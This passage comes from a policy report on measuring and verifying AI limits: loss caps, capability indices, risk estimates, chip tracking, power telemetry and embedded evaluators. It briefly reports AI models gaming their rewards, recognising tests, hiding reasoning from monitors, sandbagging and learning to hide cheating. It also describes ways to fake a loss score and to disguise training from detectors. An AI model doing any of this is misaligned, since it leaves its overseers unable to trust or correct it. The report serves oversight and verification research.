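Kaplan next objects that a rule restraining only pre-training would give companies a reason to train smaller base models and improve them with more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit flaws in its scoring instead of doing the task. Models with more pre-training scored lower on Anthropic's automated measure of misalignment, which fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which could explain part of the trend. Four models from one company are also weak evidence,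 but if the trend is real, a limit on loss could push developers toward a more dangerous way of reaching the same capability.

Pachocki's worry about monitoring remains. Kaplan grants that models with stronger pre-training can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning contains. He thinks developers can still catch specific misconduct, such as tampering with a test, if they strengthen the separate monitoring models as the models they monitor grow.

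### How to fake a bad score

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily manipulate loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity on any test containing a Z would be infinite, because it would have given the correct answer a probability of zero.

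A less obvious trick would need only one uncommon token. Suppose that token makes up 0.2% of the test text, and a company trains its model to give it a probability 10^13 times too small. The error on each occurrence rises by about 30, because ln(10^13) ≈ 30, and the average rises by

0.002 × 30 = 0.06

A model with a true log-perplexity of 0.69, inside the range where Pachocki expects new abilities, would then score 0.75. The company could restore the token later with a little extra training. Auditors who read the training code and data would probably notice, and they could briefly train the model themselves to reveal anything hidden.

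Larsen and colleagues find other cases harder to judge. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, change how it splits text, or add data that worsens the score in a way that is hard to undo. Any of these changes could be a trick or an honest attempt to build a better model.

A company could also obey the limit and use the time to discover better training methods. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) takes this problem from Kaplan's reply. The unused discoveries would form an overhang like the one Calero expects from a pause, and thieves or rivals might obtain them. Larsen and colleagues don't consider this a reason to prefer no limit, because compute floors and waiting periods store up progress in similar ways. They would also restrict research on pre-training algorithms.

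They worry more that later training alone may already be enough to turn existing base models into an AI researcher better than any human. Such a system could probably build even smarter successors without breaking a perplexity limit. They still support the limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance. It would be an imperfect rule that companies could amend, and it is harder to game than a promise to present a "viable safety case".

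### Comparing scores between companies

OpenAI and Anthropic test their models on different data, so Kaplan says one can compare the shapes of the companies' curves but not their heights. Part of the problem has a simple solution in bits per byte, the measure that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested:

bits per byte = log-perplexity ÷ (0.693 × average bytes per token)

The 0.693 converts natural logarithms into bits. If a company's tokens average 4 bytes and its model's log-perplexity is 0.76, the result is 0.274 bits per byte. If the company's software splits the same text into 5% fewer tokens, each token averages 4.21 bytes and log-perplexity rises to 0.80, but the result is still 0.274.

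Choosing the text is harder. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its test text, which is code, is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models were trained on. A model trained mainly on novels would look weak on OpenAI's text for the same reason. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a common set of texts for every frontier company. The texts would have to stay secret, because a model trained on them would predict them too well, and someone would have to replace any that leaked.

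### Joining many tests on one scale

Kaplan would rather measure a model after all its training is finished, with a number such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. The method comes from educational testing, where it allows examiners to compare pupils who sat different papers. The index gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty, and it treats the expected score as

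score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

where *s* describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty gets half the questions right. With *s* = 0.1 and two invented tests, the scores would be:

| Capability | Easy test (difficulty 120) | Hard test (difficulty 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50% | 5% |
| 130 | 73% | 12% |
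| 150 | 95% | 50% |
| 160 | 98% | 73% |
| 170 | 99% | 88% |

The method starts with the scores and looks for the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulties that fit them best. If one model has a score only on the easy test and another only on the hard one, the method can still compare them, provided other models have scores on both. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, a developer can therefore put its own private tests on the same scale as public ones, even when many results are missing.

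Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that since April 2024 the best score on its capabilities index has risen about 15 points a year, almost twice the earlier rate of 8. METR's measure of how long a task models can complete shows a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024. Both changes came around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss curve was nearly flat in the same period, so the index reflected progress that did not show up in loss. The acceleration came too early to show that AI was speeding up its own development. Reasoning training was new and cheap in 2024, and some of the faster growth could fade as that training becomes expensive.

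A limit on the index would need a generous margin for error. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7, with a range of 159.0 to 164.9, and Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a range of 159.3 to 165.8. If the limit were 163, nobody could say with confidence whether either model had crossed it. A regulator who wanted to be fairly sure that no model had crossed the limit would have to stop companies about three points early, which is about ten weeks of progress at 15 points a year. Scores also differ slightly between versions of the index. GPT-4o scores 128.8 on Epoch AI's version and 127 on Anthropic's.

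The index also reflects average ability. A model that was mediocre at most things but superb at breaking into computers could get a moderate score, so tests of specific dangerous abilities would still be needed. The public index can also include only models that outsiders can test. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's charts show three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

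### Too few hard tests

In the invented example, raising capability from 160 to 170 adds 15 percentage points on the hard test but only one on the easy test. With only the easy test, a model that scored 99% might have a capability of 170 or 190, and a few badly written questions would hide the difference. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. It can put a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound.

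In early 2026, METR used its task-length measure to estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours, but the estimate's range ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the range was wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left too few harder ones for it to fail. It would have been unclear whether a rule that applied above 24 hours covered the model.

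METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still found that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some of the new tasks require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, and graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Tasks like these may stay hard for longer, but experts have to mark many of them by hand, which is slow and can lead to disagreement.

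Unsolved research problems would be another source of hard questions. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests using them because companies justify releasing a model partly by arguing that its risk cannot exceed some level. Although solving such a problem is impressive evidence of ability, failing to solve it is only weak evidence of safety, since nobody knows how hard the problem is and models solved a number of famous ones in 2026.

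Test scores can also overstate what models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, compares benchmark results with data on how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI. On real research work, models managed much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggested, and the gap was widening. Benchmarks tend to use neat tasks with answers that a computer can check, while ordinary work is messier. The gap is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extend a benchmark's trend line. It is less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked, much as in a benchmark.

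### How far assessors agree

An estimate of risk could take account of everything the other measures leave out, including safeguards, security and how a company uses a model internally. If the estimate is right, it tracks danger by definition. But competent people arrive at very different estimates.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by Karger and colleagues, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median among forecasters with excellent records on shorter-term questions was 0.38%. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuading others, did little to narrow the gap. Risk assessors inside a company might agree more closely, because they would be forecasting over a shorter period and with much better evidence.

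METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best recent example of an assessment by people with such access. METR's researchers saw confidential material that had several plausible interpretations, and both they and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to put it together. METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR had not expected a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and Anthropic's estimate six weeks earlier had been at least 1.5 times.

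These figures describe how fast research is going now, which should be easier to estimate than the probability of an event that has never happened. If the uncertainty about risk were only as large as METR's uncertainty about speed, a central estimate of 0.7% a month would have a range of about 0.46% to 1.05%, which includes a ceiling of 1%, and the real uncertainty is probably much larger. Outsiders could not easily settle a dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

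A better test of agreement would be to give several assessors the same evidence from one company, have each write down an estimate before talking to the others, and compare the estimates. The AI Futures Project's plan for several independent assessors would produce such data from the first month. A regulator could use the data to decide how much to trust the average estimate before basing a binding ceiling on it.

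### Which measure does best

On current evidence, risk estimates in principle track danger best, and a capability index does so best among the measures companies can already calculate. Compute is clearly the easiest to compare across developers. Which measure stays most reliable as a target depends on whether a company tries to fake the number or get around it.

| Measure | Rises with danger | Comparable across developers | Holds up as a target |
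|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely, and less so each year | Best | Hard to fake, easy to get round |
| Log-perplexity | Follows pre-training only | Needs shared texts and bits per byte | Possible to fake, easy to get round |
| Capability index | Best available now, while hard tests last | Within about three points | Possible to fake, hard to get round |
| Estimated risk | Best in principle | Poor so far | Depends on the assessors' independence |

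Compute is hard to fake because an operation either took place or did not, but a company can get around a compute limit without cheating by training more efficiently. An index measured on the finished model prevents this, though the model may do worse on the tests than it could. A company has some reason to avoid such underperformance in a model it sells, because customers look at the same scores, but it doesn't have that reason for a model it uses only internally.

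Under Kaplan's alternative, companies would report a capability index, test directly whether a model can evade its monitors, and track how much AI is speeding up AI research, and auditors inside the companies would check the results. If three measures each independently missed 30% of dangerous models, all three would miss only 2.7%. If each also wrongly flagged 10% of harmless models, 27% of harmless models would be flagged by at least one. The benefit shrinks when the measures tend to miss the same models. The model o1 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o and probably needed less than a tenth more training compute, so adding a limit on loss to a limit on compute would have done little to catch it. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o.

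## How compute limits can be verified

Inspectors can count operations only on the chips they know about. To verify a compute cap, they therefore have to find any undeclared chips and confirm that nobody uses the declared ones for a forbidden training run.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart studied how the United States and China could check each other even if one of them tried hard to cheat. Most of the methods needed years of development, though they thought physical access to data centers could often make up for missing technology. The methods also differ in how much of a company's work they expose.

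| Method | What it can detect | What it needs | Readiness | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and a chip register | Chips missing from declared sites | Records from makers and owners | Usable now, with gaps for older chips | Who owns how many chips |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Large undeclared data centers | Images and utility records | Usable now for large sites | Almost nothing |
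| Inspections | Missing or extra chips | Physical access | Usable now | The size and layout of a site |
| Cloud providers' reports | Customers renting enough chips for a large run | Providers' records | Records exist, but few proposals use them | Customers' names and usage |
| On-chip mechanisms | Chips that move or do unapproved work | Tamper-resistant hardware | Location checks are close; the rest needs development | From location alone to details of the work |
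| Workload telemetry | Training disguised as other work | Trustworthy sensors | Laboratory tests and simulations | The type of work, but not its content |
| Partial re-running | False declarations | Code, data and a trusted data center | Not ready | Code, data and models |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects of any size | Safe channels, rewards and protection | Usable now | Whatever the person reports |

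Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals by purpose. Seven proposals include a register of chip locations and seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running declared work. The proposals by Al Ramiah and Aguirre would both ban training above a fixed limit, but neither includes a measure for finding hidden chips. This is a serious gap because Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as limits get lower. Inspectors can check declared chips at any limit, but a lower limit forces them to look for smaller clusters.

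### Finding undeclared chips

Verification could start with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could identify the owners of most of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s, a tenth of them running together at 40% utilization could perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

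If inspectors track every new chip from one of the few factories to a declared data center, they have to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Smugglers can still divert chips after a sale. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so a billion dollars would buy about 32,000 of them.

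Satellites can find large data centers by their cooling equipment. The table describes three cluster sizes, following Koopmanschap and Barten, and shows how long each would take to reach two of the proposed or existing thresholds, again at 40% utilization.

| Cluster | Power | Visible from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small | 3 days | 10 months |
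| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; fits in a 12-meter container | 10 months | 80 years |

An automated classifier of satellite images found every data center above 10 MW in a test sample and missed all four below it. That would be good enough for a cap of 10^26 FLOP, which a single cluster too small to detect would need many months or years to exceed, but not for the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could reach in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out even a larger site, with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, if its owner actively conceals it.

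Electricity records have similar limits. One estimate puts the number of data centers above 10 MW worldwide at between 335 and 1,325. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power at a steady rate, as data centers do. A 0.1 MW data center looks like millions of ordinary commercial customers. These records are more useful for deciding where to send inspectors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images this way, to check states' declarations about their nuclear activities and to plan visits.

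Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for data centers, because new training methods increasingly let several distant sites train a model together. A search for single large buildings could therefore miss a large training run.

Inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none leave. They would not read any code. Inspectors learn more if the owner cannot prepare for the visit. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state have inspectors sent to any site in another member state at short notice, and the inspected state may not refuse. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), no country has ever used this right.

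Companies that rent out chips know who their customers are and how many chip-hours each one buys. If they reported this to a regulator, it could add up what each customer rents from different companies and see who has enough computing power for a forbidden training run. Only two of the eight proposals would require these companies to identify their customers. Billing records don't show what customers used the chips for, so the companies also need a way to recognise training without reading customers' data.

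### Checks built into the chip

A server can help verify a chip's location by sending it a signal and measuring how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply completes the round trip within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. The chip signs each reply with a secret key, and the method depends on that key staying inside the chip.

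*Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University policy research group CSET, judges this system, backed by physical inspections, to be the most robust and feasible way to verify location. It expects the cost to be manageable but not trivial and warns that the method's serious shortcomings have received too little attention.

The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules in the proposed US Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had no written confirmation of this, and Nvidia did not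 comment.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March, which gives the government up to a year to require a security mechanism for chips in foreign countries. Options include signals from the chip and "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, criticises the inspection option because the bill does not say that visits must be unannounced. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that in early December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The bill is aimed at smuggling and covers only chips abroad, so it would not create the worldwide register that a compute cap requires.

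Other mechanisms would check or restrict what a chip does. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor attached to an AI chip that could save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it communicates with. An enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

A simpler idea is to limit how much data can flow in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. Answering customers requires far less data flow than training a model across several groups. If a group produces 100,000 tokens a second at 4 bytes each, a connection of 400 kilobytes per second is enough. To train a 70-billion-parameter model together, groups would have to exchange an update for every parameter. At 2 bytes per parameter, each update would be 140 gigabytes and take four days to send over the same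 connection. Training requires many thousands of these updates. Better methods for training across distant sites would reduce this difference. The limit requires access to the hardware but reveals nothing about a company's code.

### Recognising training from outside

Training and inference place different loads on a chip, so measurements of power, temperature and memory use can help distinguish them. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine such measurements once a second from counters built into Nvidia chips. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, including many in which they disguised training as something else. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06% of non-training work as training.

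Unfamiliar disguises were harder to detect. Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises with full knowledge of an earlier classifier, and the improved classifier caught between 43% and 87% of the disguises it had not seen before. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips. That result is more relevant to a compute cap, because a large training run needs thousands of chips.

The false alarms would still be a burden. If a regulator checked 1,000 clusters once and five were training illegally, a classifier with these error rates would flag all or nearly all of the five, along with about 30 that had done nothing wrong. Because most alarms would be false, an alarm would be a reason to send an inspector but a poor basis for a penalty.

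The counters expose no code or data, but the chip owner controls the software that reports them. An outside sensor avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. They also tested four disguises, each against a classifier trained on only the other three. The classifier detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, or at least 98% with an extra rule. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

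*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learns what the declared work looks like, rather than what forbidden work looks like, and flags anything different. In a day of testing on one chip, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The chip ran inference for less than half an hour of those 8.8 hours and was idle for the rest, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms on a busy chip. Even one alarm per 8.8 hours would be too many at scale, because 10,000 individually monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 alarms an hour. The monitor also depends on a complete and honest recording of the declared work. If the recording is faulty, the monitor may raise alarms constantly or, worse, miss training without any sign that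 something is wrong. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and regularly test the monitor with work they know to be training.

A single meter for a whole data center would be far easier to install. Chips in a large training run alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, which gives the site's power use a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows this rhythm as it drifts. In simulated data, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real data center with many chips.

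### Checking the log and listening to insiders

A company could keep a log of everything its chips do, and inspectors could re-run a random sample of the jobs to see whether they get the same results. If a fraction *f* of the logged jobs is false, the chance that a sample of *n* jobs includes at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − f)^n

A sample of 60 jobs has about a 95% chance of including at least one false entry if 5% of entries are false, but only a 45% chance if 1% are.

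The chip-hours that the log leaves unexplained must also be too few for a forbidden run. A cluster of 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 99% of them, the remaining 72,000 are enough for about 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilization. That is a tenth of the draft treaty's ceiling on training, but it equals the treaty's limit on post-training.

Re-running a job requires the company's code, data and sometimes a partly trained model, which are what the company most wants to protect. Scher and Thiergart propose re-running jobs in a data center that both sides trust not to leak secrets. They say this would be very difficult and think development has to start early.

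Whistleblowers can expose a project without any of this technology, however small its cluster is. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Asylum for a whistleblower's family might also help. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill offering people who report chip smuggling the same share of fines and protection from retaliation, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A small project could still escape exposure, because it employs few people and perhaps none of them will talk.

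### Combining imperfect checks

Suppose three checks each catch a violation 60% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so together they catch about 94%. A fourth check of the same quality would raise this to 97%.

Real checks are seldom independent, because a violation that one check misses is often hard for the others to catch. Suppose half of all violations are careless and each check catches 90% of those, while the other half are well hidden and each check catches 30%. Each check still catches 60% overall. Together, the three catch 99.9% of the careless violations but only 65.7% of the hidden ones, or about 83% of all violations. In the worst case, all three rely on the same false register of chips and miss the same 40%, so the second and third checks add nothing.

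The simulated power meter illustrates this dependence. Kimpson and colleagues detected training in 27% of five-minute windows when it used the most effective disguise. If detection in each of a day's 288 windows were independent, every run would set off about 78 alarms, compared with three at an honest site, and none would escape detection. In fact, 13% of runs escaped detection for the whole day, because the disguise worked consistently better for some runs than for others. Training with this disguise took 93% more compute in a small experiment.

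A regulator gains more by adding a different kind of check than by repeating the same one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks, some on the chip, some outside it and some that rely on people. For example, an employee could still report a secret project even if a chip's security had a flaw.

A power meter alone is nearly useless for counting a chip's operations because the energy needed per operation varies so much, but other verification methods can sometimes supply the missing information. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computation a meter could fail to rule out on an Nvidia A100. With only the meter and a check of the declared number format, the answer was 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips run faster in some number formats than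 in others.

If inspectors can also re-run the declared work and know the chip's clock speed, the hidden share falls to 34%. If they can assume that hidden work resembles ordinary AI computation, the share falls to 7.1%, and a narrower range for the chip's idle power reduces it to 5.9%. Inspectors cannot reliably observe the clock speed today, and without it, re-running the work barely improves on the first figure.

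Even hiding 5.9% of operations could be enough to break a low cap. If a cluster of 10,000 H100s hid that share, the hidden operations could reach 10^24 in 20 days but would take more than five years to reach 10^26. These methods, like satellites, work much better for a high cap than for a low one.

### Limits on research

Some proposals would also restrict research on better algorithms. Such a restriction is harder to verify than a compute cap, because the research can require very little compute. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of these innovations needed fewer than eight H100s to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s can perform in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

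The task is less hopeless because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a bigger and more visible cluster. It also helps that probably only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. Scher guesses that making such research illegal would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls this figure speculative.

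Scher lists 28 mechanisms. Eight concern secret projects, 12 concern declared organisations, 5 concern the use of declared chips, and 3 aim to stop dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, which both exist already, would probably work best against secret projects. At declared companies, AI software could read all code and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors would see few trade secrets. Somebody would have to check that the software reviewed everything and that nobody had manipulated it. Auditors could also work at these companies full time, as federal inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

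Limits on compute and on research can reinforce each other. If inspectors review the code for training runs on declared clusters, a secret group that discovers a better algorithm on eight chips cannot use it on a large declared cluster without revealing it to the inspectors. The group could still use the algorithm on a hidden cluster.

Workload telemetry is less useful for verifying limits on research than limits on training. An AI agent doing forbidden research and an agent serving a customer both run inference, so their power use may look similar. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to screen users' prompts and the model's answers, which would intrude much more on privacy. Auditors of the AI Futures Project's compute floors would face the same problem.

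Automation will change the problem again, because copies of an AI system are harder to find than human researchers and will not necessarily report their employer's violations. But monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Scher warns that governments could misuse the more intrusive methods to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

Scher considers secret data centers the hardest verification problem, and one that will get harder once models can do research by themselves. Until then, a hidden project needs both chips and rare experts, which gives investigators two ways to find it. After that, it needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, so an agreement would be easier to verify if it began before then.

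## How capability results and safety reports can be checked

Inspectors can check a compute cap mainly by finding chips and monitoring their use, without seeing a company's models. The other rules depend on facts that only the company knows, so someone independent has to inspect the company from the inside. A capability limit may apply to a model that never goes on sale, a risk ceiling depends on how well the company guards and monitors its models, and a safety report may describe incidents that only employees saw.

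### What an evaluator has to see

Evaluators need access to unreleased models because a company's best model may be unreleased, as Anthropic's charts showed. Checking a capability limit only on public models would miss that model. Companies can give this access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

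Testing only the finished model is not enough. If a company penalises cheating until its tests no longer detect any, a model that has stopped cheating can look the same as one that has learned to hide it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, therefore wants outsiders to examine versions of the model saved during training, the tasks and rewards the company used, and how the company responded to warning signs.

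According to METR, investigators need to run the models involved in an incident, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to find out what caused the behaviour (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

Evaluators can use compute logs to check whether a company has told them about every large training run. If a log contains a run of 10^26 FLOP that matches no model in the safety report, they can ask the company about it. Hardware checks can help establish that the log is complete.

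Evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that this can make evaluations less rigorous, and note that the EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access without defining the term.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

The idea of embedded evaluators comes partly from banking, where regulators sometimes station supervisors inside a bank. In the September 2026 essay that committed Anthropic to the practice, Amodei wrote that the evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them.

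On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had started work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing.

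| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may publicly object | None named |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

Anthropic has also asked its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

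The arrangement is weaker than bank supervision. Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate. Krell expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. More staff would solve the workload problem, but only a law could give evaluators the right to stay when the company wants them to leave.

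Companies have reasons to be careful about which evaluators they admit. They worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, and thieves also target evaluators. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has given

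Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. On November 16, the company announced agreements with four research organisations. The table draws on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may withhold information and selects which staff they can speak with |
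| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers only that run at first |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study models' inner workings to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Boise State Public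 Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported both the complaint and the reply.

Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects, which were voluntary for OpenAI, but notes that none of them checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list. The projects may still reveal important things about particular models, but a rival could not use them to verify whether OpenAI was observing a shared capability limit.

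### Eleven weeks of data from Anthropic

METR's October 2026 assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. METR wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change was due to AI, and what might slow it down. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic supplied data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. The data included test scores for unreleased models, training compute, measures of training efficiency, staff surveys and the amount of code written. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information.

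METR found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

As The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports, employees who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That sounds hard to square with a pace that only doubled, but the two figures are compatible. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

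1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12) ≈ 2

Still, the figure of 12 came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. This is some of the best evidence for giving evaluators deep access, since a team that stopped after the first batch of data might have published a different answer.

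Anthropic could redact anything in the roughly 100-page report. METR could say only what access it had, that redactions existed, and whether its conclusions depended on them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the many redactions make the work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration would show others how to go faster. METR's newer terms as an embedded evaluator are better because they limit redactions to narrow categories.

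### Six days at OpenAI

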